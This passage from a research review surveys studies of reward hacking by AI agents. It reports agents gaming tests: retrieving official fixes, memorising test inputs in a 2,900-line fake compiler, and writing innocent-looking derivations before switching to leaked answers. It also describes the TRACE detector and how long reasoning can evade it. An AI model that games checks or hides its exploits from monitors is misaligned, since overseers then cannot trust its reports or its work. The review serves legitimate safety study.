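The evidence on individual models also conflicts. Gui found almost no such behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, while Jain's automated auditor classified 63% of the same model's successful runs at maximum effort on SWE-Bench Pro as having retrieved the fix. Gui used only 20 problems, and the agents could read files but not change them and had no internet access. The difference suggests that how often a model cheats depends heavily on which shortcuts its environment makes easy.

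*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews this literature for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, but suggests that they may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier ways to cheat are blocked. Rogero also reports that 72% of the exploits in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* came with an explicit justification in the reasoning trace, which counts against the idea that most gaming is instinctive.

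More attempts at a task may not help either. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would, without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering separately, and a hidden test would check them together.

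Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests and much worse on the hidden ones. Letting them keep revising didn't reliably close the gap, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often widened. The gap in those runs also grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent put considerable work into its shortcut, writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had simply memorised the test inputs.

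Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, which is too broad. An agent that builds each feature correctly but never makes the features work together may have neglected the connections, or it may be unable to manage a program that large. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if inability were part of the cause. The user gets much the same result either way, because the extra work went into passing tests that the agent could see.

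### How much reasoning an exploit needs

If a shortcut saves effort, unusually low effort might reveal it. The length of the reasoning trace is a poor measure of effort, because a model can settle on an answer immediately and then write a long justification. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead measured how early in the trace the model could earn its reward.

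Their method, called TRACE, cuts the trace off at various points and forces the model to answer straight away. Let *R*(*q*) be the average reward when the model has only the first fraction *q* of its trace. The TRACE score is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ *R*(*q*) d*q*

Suppose an honest model can't answer correctly until it has written 90% of its trace, and always can after that. Its score is 0.1. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn the reward from 10% of its trace onwards and score 0.9, even if both traces are equally long.

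The researchers planted loopholes and trained small Qwen models to use them. In one set of math problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader also accepted any negative number. As a model learned to exploit the loophole, its TRACE score rose sharply, while the score of a model trained without the loophole stayed flat. Trace length changed similarly for both models.

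TRACE also detected cheating better than a larger language model that read the traces. On the disguised-answer problems, its F1 score (which combines how many exploits a method catches with how often its alarms are right) was close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The traces looked innocent because the cheating models wrote plausible derivations and switched to the leaked answer at the end.

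A model can score high without cheating. For example, a model that finds the answer to an easy sum immediately but keeps rechecking it will also earn the reward early in its trace. Wang, Joshi and colleagues handle this by comparing each model with its own average before training, which assumes that it wasn't cheating then. The method also requires reading the full trace and interrupting it, which outsiders can't do when a model's reasoning is private.

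A larger problem is that TRACE relies on exploits being easier than honest work. In the three-route example, it should catch the obvious shortcut, but an agent that reasons for 15,000 tokens before finding the official answer might earn its reward only near the end, as an honest agent would. Sol's habit of solving the bug first and then copying the fix would be just as hard to spot. Low effort is therefore a useful sign of cheating mainly when the agent's reasoning is tightly limited.

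### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can lower accuracy even when nothing in the task encourages cheating. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

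In the traces, the models tried to use everything in the prompt. Some briefly considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers. Models also made mistakes when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, because they applied the complicated solution they remembered. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. This looks like a trained habit triggered by the question's wording.

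In the task most relevant to neglect, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As its reasoning budget increased, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

These failures don't appear in every model or task. On the grades task, Qwen3-32B improved with a larger budget and several other models showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. How they varied the length of reasoning also matters. In some experiments they asked for more reasoning with phrases such as "think harder", and that wording could suggest to a model that a simple question has a catch. In others they sampled five answers to each question and sorted them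 by length, but an answer may be long because the attempt was already going badly.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted answers by length. Without distracting material, longer reasoning went with better results on two benchmarks and worse results on two others. When distracting material was present, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark tested. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning and later falls, partly because models sometimes find the right answer and then change it to a wrong one while checking it.

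The results on the grades task conflict with rational inattention, in which an agent with a larger budget never gives less attention to something important and extra information never lowers its expected payoff. The two could be reconciled if the model's idea of what was important changed as it reasoned, and there is some evidence that it did. When the researchers put 8 or 16 examples of real students and their grades in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study hours at every budget, and the decline largely disappeared. The model could use the right fact all along, but without examples, more reasoning gave it more opportunities to decide against using it.
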